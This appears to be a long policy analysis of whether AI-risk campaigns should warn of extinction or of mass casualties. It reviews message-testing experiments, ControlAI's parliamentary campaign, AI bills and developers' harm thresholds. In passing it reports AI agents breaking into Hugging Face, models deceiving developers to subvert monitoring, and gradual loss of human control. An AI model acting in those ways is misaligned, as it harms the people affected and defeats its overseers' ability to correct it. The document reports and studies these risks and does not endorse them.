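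Polls can't show whether a message causes concern, because people who already worry may pay more attention to warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effects of such messages in three preregistered online experiments (with the plan recorded in advance) on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about harms it already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

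The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe raised fear of catastrophe without displacing concern about present harms such as job losses and biased decisions, which still worried people much more. An extinction claim can therefore raise concern, but not enough to overtake the concerns people already have. The result doesn't help much with the choice between extinction and mass casualties, because Hoes and Gilardi group catastrophic and existential risk together.

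### Has fear of losing control declined?

Two accounts of public concern about loss of control contradict each other, although both draw on the Seismic Foundation's work. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, reports that concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years while campaigners were talking more about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the foundation's staff, reports that concern has held steady at around 60 percent and cites the five-country survey among its sources.

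That survey took place once, in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each country, so it can't show a two-year decline by itself. The earlier figure presumably comes from another poll. Unless both polls put the same question to similar people, much of the apparent fall could come from the wording. For example, the share of people who say that loss of control is likely can differ from the share who say that it concerns them, or that it is among their main concerns.

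Other polls make a halving look unlikely. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, 63 percent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* reports that attitudes to AI across 32 countries have barely moved since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. That survey measures excitement and nervousness about AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence. Concern about loss of control was probably widespread and fairly stable up to 2025. No figure specifically about loss of control is recent enough to show how people reacted to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026.

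### Choosing the best and worst message

Trippenbach and colleagues also directly compared extinction with other claims. They surveyed 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

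The experiment used best-worst choice, also called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the participant chose the most and the least compelling. If someone sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as the best and D as the worst, we know the order of every pair except B and C. That is five of the six possible comparisons, since A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D.

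Each participant answered 15 such questions and so saw each message three or four times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The method avoids a common problem with ratings, which is that people tend to give high marks to everything. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

A message that appears 1,000 times and is the best choice 300 times and the worst 200 times scores 0.1.

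Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, while people more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest score. The paper's abstract ranks it last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

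These results rank the messages against each other but don't measure how much any message achieves. Every question produces one best choice and one worst choice, so the messages' simple scores add up to zero. Some messages must therefore score above zero and others below it, whether all 18 make people keener to act or none does. The study also had no control group of people who saw no message. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action", which a ranking alone can't show. The extinction messages may have motivated people somewhat less than the others did, not motivated them at all, or even put them off.

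Weapons of mass destruction, the study's closest theme to a mass-casualty claim, scored higher than extinction. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners who want to lead with mass deaths, but the two themes differ in more than the number of people who might die. People already know and fear such weapons, and a warning about them suggests a human attacker rather than an uncontrolled AI system. The weapons theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, and Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about world security at the time probably raised its score.

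Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One of the mental health messages had a chatbot user say that AI was a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". It did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from zero. A single awkward sentence could also have lowered the average for existential risk, or a good one could have raised the average for weapons.

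### A British trial

Social Change Lab, which had earlier surveyed the public about Just Stop Oil, planned a different design. According to its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, separate groups would read about different harms from AI, including job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The lab planned to measure what people intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. This design suits the problem better than best-worst choice, because people outside a survey rarely see four warnings side by side and pick the best.

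The lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms from AI scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

The author gives no formula for these scores, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the index to the most effective harm. If so, a score of 14 means that extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harms. For example, environmental harms might have raised willingness to act by seven percentage points and extinction by one, or environmental harms by 35 points and extinction by five. In either case, the score would not mean that only 14 percent of people were willing to act on extinction.

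Extinction came last in both studies. Because they used different methods in different countries, the result is less likely to be an accident of one design. The studies agree less about what works best. Jobs came first in the American study, but in the British one they came well behind environmental harms, a theme the American study did not include. Trippenbach and colleagues describe focus groups that may help explain why jobs did less well in Britain. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

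Concern is a poor guide to willingness here. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60 percent) than on jobs (57 percent), but in the British trial, jobs scored 20 points higher than relationships.

The ranking may also change with the news. The lab's researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in people's written answers during the peak week of a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Both studies were done before the break-in by OpenAI's agents and before September 2026, when several AI researchers publicly warned of extinction. A danger that seemed abstract to participants in March may seem less so after an incident they can picture.

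### From willingness to action

By the end of the British trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a promise to act, and the result shows that many people will sign a petition that is in front of them. But the figure covers people who had read about all the different harms, so it doesn't show that fewer signed after reading about extinction.

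A trial of this size could easily miss such a difference. The lab proposed eight groups, and if it kept that number, each had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Willingness is not a reliable substitute for behaviour, since persuasion doesn't always change attitudes and behaviour together. Large experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade people to sign petitions and give money to charity found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour.

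Actual campaigns seem to support the trial's findings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares a February 2026 protest in London by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, PauseAI's largest. The petition collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. More than 800 community groups across the United States are organising against data centres, and in 2025 they stalled construction worth more than $156 billion.

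The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. The Pennsylvania campaign also opposed a particular building, and people nearby could refuse permission for it. PauseAI was asking governments and companies around the world to stop an industry. A group that warned of mass deaths from AI, or of unemployment, would have had the same difficulty. The difference in support therefore reflects what each campaign asked for as much as the danger it described.

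Trippenbach and colleagues also use internet searches as a sign of interest. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. News of suicides connected with chatbots produced much larger peaks in searches for "AI suicide", and after the third such case, in August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" rose too. People who search for a news story want to know what happened, but that doesn't mean they would write to a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues call such data illustrative and recommend counting donations and memberships instead.

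Another difficulty is that people in message tests usually don't hear from anyone who opposes the message. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied what might happen once AI becomes a party-political issue. They found that AI and automation hardly feature in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe and the United States. In a preregistered survey experiment in late 2024, they asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about policies to encourage automation, restrain it or compensate people for it. They write in their subtitle that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential".

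This finding could affect any core claim about AI. It also makes the message tests harder to apply to a real campaign, because the tests took place before most people had heard a party's position on AI. Data centres are already becoming an issue in the American midterm elections. A message about jobs or electricity bills that wins in a survey may lose some of its appeal if one party adopts it.

### Why does extinction come last?

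Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction claims are weak: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers draw all three from work on other subjects and acknowledge that there is no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. The message test results fit some of the explanations better than others.

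The first explanation draws on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death become defensive and cling to the views they already have. This may weaken an extinction message, but it doesn't explain why extinction did worse than other messages that brought death to mind. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in the American test, though they could kill the participants too. Messages about children came second, even though people in the focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

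Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. People who expect AI to improve at a steady pace may dismiss a warning that it could soon escape human control. Most Americans in the October 2025 poll considered catastrophe likely, which weakens this explanation, although Trippenbach and colleagues say that the public considers it unlikely. The bias could still make people think that they have plenty of time. Social Change Lab found that people were more willing to act on harms that are happening now, but a preference for dealing with present problems first would explain that equally well.

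The third explanation, that people respond to what they can relate to themselves, fits the results best. It explains why warnings about jobs did well in the American test and why a disaster that nobody has experienced scored low. Trippenbach and colleagues also use it to explain why *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, affected American opinion in 1983. Millions of people then remembered the Second World War, and pictures of Hiroshima were familiar. On this view, a warning that an AI-designed virus could kill millions has an advantage over one about extinction, because people remember COVID-19.

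People also respond to threats to others. Messages about children ranked second among Americans without children. In Britain, messages about environmental harms beat those about job losses, even though job losses are more personal for most people. Social Change Lab attributes this partly to concern for others, especially those people feel responsible for. An extinction claim could in principle appeal to that concern, since everyone's children would die, but a message about the whole species doesn't mention anyone in particular.

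### Fear, efficacy and anger

The three explanations leave out whether people think they can do anything about the threat, which is the first factor that research on frightening messages would suggest. According to the extended parallel process model, a common theory in health psychology, people first judge how serious a threat is and whether it applies to them. If it worries them, they then judge whether there is a remedy that works and that they can carry out. People who think there is one try to deal with the danger, while the rest try to control their fear by denying the danger or thinking about something else.

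This would explain why frightening messages generally worked in health campaigns, where a doctor who frightens a smoker can also tell him how to quit. It would also explain why activists against nuclear weapons lost confidence as they dwelt on a threat that no individual could remove.

Extinction from AI looks more like the nuclear case. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that an outcome where everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue and makes people feel powerless. (The post credits this point to Trippenbach and colleagues, but their third barrier is the lack of personal reference.) Some campaigners who do fear an AI catastrophe have reached a similar view. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* observes that many people expect a disaster and think they can't affect it, then offers them seven things to do, starting with talking candidly to friends and family.

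If the main problem is that people feel unable to prevent the harm, mass-casualty claims will suffer from it too, because an ordinary person can do no more about an AI system that kills ten million people than about one that kills everybody. Adding a credible remedy should then help both claims, and might matter more than the choice between them. The existing tests can't confirm this, because the themes they compare differ both in the size of the harm and in how easily an ordinary person can imagine preventing it.

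Anger may matter more than fear. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people acted. In experiments on other political subjects, Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues found that negative emotions, anger much more than fear, increase support for policies such as trade protection, redistribution and climate measures. A Gallup poll found that the share of Generation Z Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 percent in a year, according to Newswav's *Anxiety around AI is growing rapidly in the US, research shows*.

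This gives campaigners a reason to say who is responsible, which the Center for AI Safety's statement doesn't do. People usually get angry with somebody, such as the owner of a data centre that raises their electricity bill. An extinction claim can also name a culprit, such as a company that builds a system its own staff think might kill everyone. That message would probably provoke more anger than a warning that blames nobody, but the two would differ in blame as well as tone, so a test would need a mass-casualty message that assigns the same blame.

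But anger doesn't reliably produce action. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions and the posts that shared them on X. Outrage in the posts helped petitions spread, but didn't always lead more people to sign. The British finding also may not mean that anger led people to sign, because the lab assigned only the harm people read about, not the emotion they felt. People already inclined to protest may have been more likely both to get angry and to sign.

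### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared messages that describe the same danger and differ only in how many people might die. Such messages would be easy to write. One group could read the Center for AI Safety's statement, and another could read the same sentence with millions of deaths in place of extinction. A third group would read nothing about AI, to show whether either message has any effect.

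An experiment comparing claims about extinction with claims about mass casualties would have to keep everything else the same. If one message concerns loss of control and the other a terrorist with a virus, a difference in readers' responses could come from the cause of the disaster rather than its scale. It is better for both messages to describe a system that people can't control, and then to repeat the test with a virus in both. Both groups should also see the same speaker and the same request, such as a petition for independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful system. Small differences in wording need attention too, because a message about an AI that "wants" to kill people may affect readers differently from one about an AI that malfunctions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a study of this kind of wording that included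 questions about loss of control.

The speaker's effect is worth testing separately, since people may accept an extinction claim from a computer scientist but dismiss it from a campaigner. A preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), offers a model. It varied both the content and the source of messages about AI and the environment, and included a control group.

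The experiment would need a large sample, because two warnings about deadly AI will probably differ less in their effects than a warning about extinction and one about water supplies. Suppose 25 percent of people sign the petition after one message and 28 percent after the other. Researchers would need about 3,400 people in each group, or about 10,000 including the control group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited roughly that many people across their three experiments. Researchers would also need to contact the participants again some weeks later, since a campaign depends on people who are still willing to act by then.

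## Which claims persuade legislators and enter the law?

British legislators have been more willing to sign a warning of extinction than message tests on the public would suggest. ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began briefing them in late 2024 and asking each to sign a short statement. García Martínez, who leads the group's work in Parliament, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs and aides who saw the draft told the group, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". But by February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

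ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of the main AI firms have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then says that specialised AIs "boost growth, innovation, and public services", but that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It ends by saying that Britain can secure the benefits and mitigate the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

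On extinction, the statement says only that eminent people have said AI could kill everyone, which is true however dangerous AI is. The signatories themselves assert only that superintelligence would compromise security and that the government should keep a promise to regulate. ControlAI chose this wording deliberately, and it makes the extinction claim much easier to sign. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that if an adviser tells an MP that AI poses an extinction risk, the MP asks how, and the adviser has to prove it. If the adviser hands over the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* with its list of signatories, the MP starts asking why such people are worried.

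### How good was the success rate?

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers who had met ControlAI had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a later assessment by lgonza, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It reports that 48.5 percent of meetings with people who had not already signed led to a signature. There had been a little over 160 meetings, so even if none were with existing signatories, that rate accounts for only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so presumably came from people who signed by email or before their meeting began.

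ControlAI's campaign was fast by British standards. It gathered 125 signatures in 16 months, or about 94 a year, compared with about 45 a year for Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill. This assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose. The effect of the word "extinction" can't be isolated from this comparison, because nobody offered a similar group of lawmakers a statement about mass deaths. ControlAI's staff also met lawmakers in person, followed up persistently and asked supporters for introductions, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who don't reply.

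The result refutes the prediction that the word would put everyone off. It also suggests why legislators differ from the members of the public in the message tests, who read a few unattributed lines and could not ask questions. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises supporters to begin with concerns people already have and introduce longer-term risks later.

Even legislators who are persuaded of a risk need a course of action. One stopped García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier in her meetings. Someone had interrupted an antinuclear speech in 1984 with nearly the same question.

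### From the statement to a bill

When parliamentarians began to propose laws, they left the word "extinction" out of the operative text. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The amendment defined an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe large-scale harm to human life. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel's mass-casualty argument that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power to stop a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill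 switch' on powerful AI systems*.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence altogether. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines the banned technology as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft contains no death toll and never mentions extinction. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the same definition from Sobel's bill.

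A court would find even this hard to apply, since nobody can safely test whether a system can neutralise the British army. The draft therefore relies on signs that a developer is getting close. It lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. If a developer's work materially improves one of these skills, the court presumes a substantial risk that it could lead to superintelligence. A developer who recklessly disregards that risk could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

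This makes the offence easier to prove, but also extends the law to systems that are far from able to overpower a state. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July already had some of the first skill. A prosecutor could rely on an improvement in hacking without showing how it would lead to the British government's defeat, let alone human extinction.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of a ban. Of the 125 who signed the milder statement calling for regulation, 93 sat at Westminster, so the call for a ban drew at least three-quarters as many Westminster signatories.

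The government did not support the bill. It was due for its second reading on 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government backing, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out. The government also rejected a kill switch. It did say it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The extinction claim has therefore won ControlAI attention and supporters but no law yet, and ministers have responded only to the part of its argument about security.

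### An American bill that does name the end of humanity

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, puts something very close to the extinction claim into a legal definition. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly break certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison.

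Because it includes disempowerment, the bill covers existential catastrophe as well as extinction. But that part would be very hard to enforce on its own, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could destroy humanity, presumably with expert testimony about something that has never happened. The rest of the bill is easier to administer because it depends on the amount of computing used to train a system, which officials can check much more easily. It pauses the development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department has written safety rules.

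*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks the bill on this ground. It argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the more evidence the sponsors cite from current systems to show that the danger is real, the more their definition seems to cover products that millions of people use.

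Neither chamber had moved the bill beyond committee when The Standard described it. Sanders intends to reintroduce it when a new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### What the statutes count

The main laws that legislatures have passed on advanced AI define much smaller disasters. The table gives their definitions and those in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The weapons in the last column are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

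| Law | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Routes named |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024), "critical harm" | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million, as an alternative for cyberattacks and crimes by AI | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by an AI under limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity |
| California SB 53 (2025), "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion in a single incident | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by an AI without meaningful oversight; an AI evading the control of its developer or user |
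| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025), "critical harm" | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons; serious crimes by an AI without meaningful human intervention |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026), "catastrophic risk" | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| European Union AI Act (2024), "systemic risk" | None | None | The accompanying code of practice names weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation |

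The European definition is much looser than the American ones. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. That impact can come from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which names four risks that every signatory has to assess.

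Legislators in California and New York prefer numbers because a legal duty needs a test that someone outside the company can apply. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and address catastrophic risk. If the law used only the word "catastrophic", each company could decide for itself what counted. SB 53 also replaced the phrase "mass casualties", used in its predecessor SB 1047, with a number. SB 1047 never specified how many deaths the phrase meant, so the courts would have had to decide.

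Legislators use computing power or revenue, rather than the number of deaths, to decide which companies a law covers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. The number of deaths specified in SB 53 defines which dangers a company must consider, so the duty applies even if no one has died.

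Legislators who fear extinction gain little by adding it to such a definition, because a threshold of more than 50 deaths already covers it. Under SB 53, a developer that takes seriously the possibility of its model escaping and exterminating humanity must already assess that risk. Legislators who think the idea absurd can vote for the same text because of bioweapons. Extinction would also be useless as a threshold for penalties after the event, since nobody would be alive to bring a case.

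### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies used death tolls in their safety policies before legislators did. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set almost the same level, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

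If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the companies' threshold for deaths is 40 times the one in SB 53. Their financial threshold is at least 200 times as high. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would fall below the companies' threshold but well above California's. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the companies mostly decide on safeguards by testing what a model can do, such as whether it gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, and nobody can say whether such help would lead to 500 deaths or 5,000.

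The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, said that catastrophic risk included existential risk. The 2025 version dropped that wording and said that the company would closely track only dangers that met several criteria, including being measurable. That rule is sensible for engineers who need to know when to add a safeguard, but it favours dangers that someone has already devised a test for. The 2025 version also placed some of the abilities most relevant to loss of control, including autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, in a second group for further research.

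### Extinction in the fight over SB 1047

The campaign for California's SB 1047 left extinction out of the bill but still had to defend the claim that AI could cause it. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement nine months earlier. The bill's findings warned of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies made the same case to Governor Gavin Newsom, warning of "severe risks, such as expanded access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure".

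Opponents still argued against the claim of extinction risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, complained that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Neither objection fits the bill, because a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage would meet its threshold for harm. But the sponsors had said publicly what they feared most, so critics could treat the bill's smaller claim as a cover for the claim about extinction.

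Developers also worried about legal liability, and researchers feared that companies would stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message doesn't mention extinction. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. Twelve days earlier, however, he had asked at a conference which risks of AI were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and said, "I can't solve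 for everything." The extinction claim may therefore have made the bill less persuasive to him, but he didn't give it as a reason for the veto.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It covers much the same harms and adds an AI that evades control, which is closer to what people who warn of extinction fear. The requirements for companies changed far more than the harms. Companies must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the bill does not restrict when they may release a model. The comparison suggests that a bill's requirements for companies affect its chances of becoming law more than the number of deaths it mentions. It can't prove this, because the bills differ in many other ways and a panel of experts advised Newsom between the two bills.

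### What a death threshold leaves out

People could lose control of AI gradually, without any single incident. Suppose companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better and faster. After twenty years, people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off without wrecking the economy. Humanity may have lost its future, even though no single event killed 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property. SB 53 would treat this as a catastrophic risk only if someone could foresee such an event resulting from it.

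The statute names an AI "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where this could lead to those 50 casualties or that $1 billion in damage. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the statute also excludes AI that kills many people one at a time. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in different homes over a year, the total would be four times the threshold, but each death would be a separate incident. Other laws can deal with such deaths, but a campaigner would be wrong to say that SB 53 covers any AI that kills more than 50 people.

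SB 53 also has a second list, however, of incidents that developers must report to the state. One is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. Another is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt. The deception item comes closest to an early warning of the disaster that the extinction claim describes.

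The list is still so narrow that the state where OpenAI is based might not require a report of the break-in at Hugging Face, which led legislators in several countries to propose bans. Nobody is known to have been injured, so the break-in would not count as a reportable loss of control. It might count as deception, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI itself, and the law exempts deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way.

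The European code of practice deals with loss of control most directly. It lists this danger separately, as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes self-replication, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources. The code sets no minimum number of deaths, so a company that signs it must consider gradual loss of control even if it expects nobody to die. But without a threshold for regulators to apply, such as more than fifty casualties, the company has considerable freedom to decide how much of this risk is acceptable.

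The 2025 version of New York's law covered AI that committed serious crimes without human intervention, but not AI that took over by lawful means. In 2026 the legislature adopted California's wording, which halved the casualty threshold and added evasion of control as a category.

### How officials and executives put it in 2026

In 2026, officials who wanted to restrict AI spoke more about control and security than about how many people could die. In January, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a debate by citing a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. When the Lords debated an international moratorium three weeks later, Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, agreed that there was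 "real danger ahead of us" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

In a written answer the previous November, the government said there was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligence, but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In February it told the Lords it would legislate "where necessary" and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These answers suggest that disbelief was not the obstacle in Britain, since a government can take a possibility seriously for years without deciding that a law is necessary.

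Many supporters used both claims, but for different purposes. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads a campaign with ControlAI, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that AI companies themselves acknowledge an "existential threat to humanity". But she asked the government to recognise a threat to national and global security. Sobel likewise described the statement's 125 supporters as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a security threat. Security is already a government responsibility, with ministers, budgets and agencies, whereas no department is in charge of preventing human extinction.

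In Washington, the Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face attack and other incidents of "AI models going rogue", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. Sanders was more explicit about the worst case. In a Senate speech late in the year, he started with the possible loss of many millions of jobs and moved on to privacy, children, data centres and cyberattacks before saying that his greatest concern was "the very future of the human race". Like ControlAI, he cited experts to support this. He said "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts", then quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Evan Hubinger, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

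Doubts about the experts' motives can weaken this borrowed authority. García Martínez reports that some parliamentarians suspect technology executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She replies that independent scientists agree with the executives and that some employees gave up millions of dollars to speak out. In an open letter calling for the United Nations to intervene, the Labour MP Darren Jones argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine.

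At least one of the executives who called for a slower pace in September described a different danger than his staff did. Hubinger spoke of AI killing all humans. His employer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, worried that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm capable of taking over the entire internet, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. Amodei's warning describes a loss of control and gives a timeframe and a mechanism, but no death toll. It is also easier to check than a claim about extinction, because a year later people will know whether AI has become capable of anything similar.

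The difference affects what each side asks for. ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a worldwide ban would reduce the threat of extinction, and that slowing down would do nothing. This follows if superintelligence will be uncontrollable whenever somebody builds it, because a delay would then only postpone the disaster. But if researchers might learn to control such systems, a few extra years could save everyone, so even someone who expects extinction at the current pace has a reason to support Amodei's plan. Accepting the extinction claim therefore does not settle whether to ask for a pause or a ban.

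## What does a campaign lose when its claim is disputed or fails?

If no AI swarm capable of taking over the internet has appeared by September 2027, critics will hold Amodei's warning against him, and probably against other people who worry about AI. Campaigners can avoid this by giving no date, but then nobody can check the claim and they never get credit for it. If they rest their whole case on one very strong claim, listeners who hear it rebutted may decide there was nothing to worry about.

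### The price of a missed date

Suppose a listener thinks a campaign is 60 percent likely to be reliable. Reliable campaigns' forecasts fail 20 percent of the time, and unreliable ones' fail 70 percent of the time. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The campaign makes a forecast, and it fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the listener's new level of trust:

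(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 30 percent

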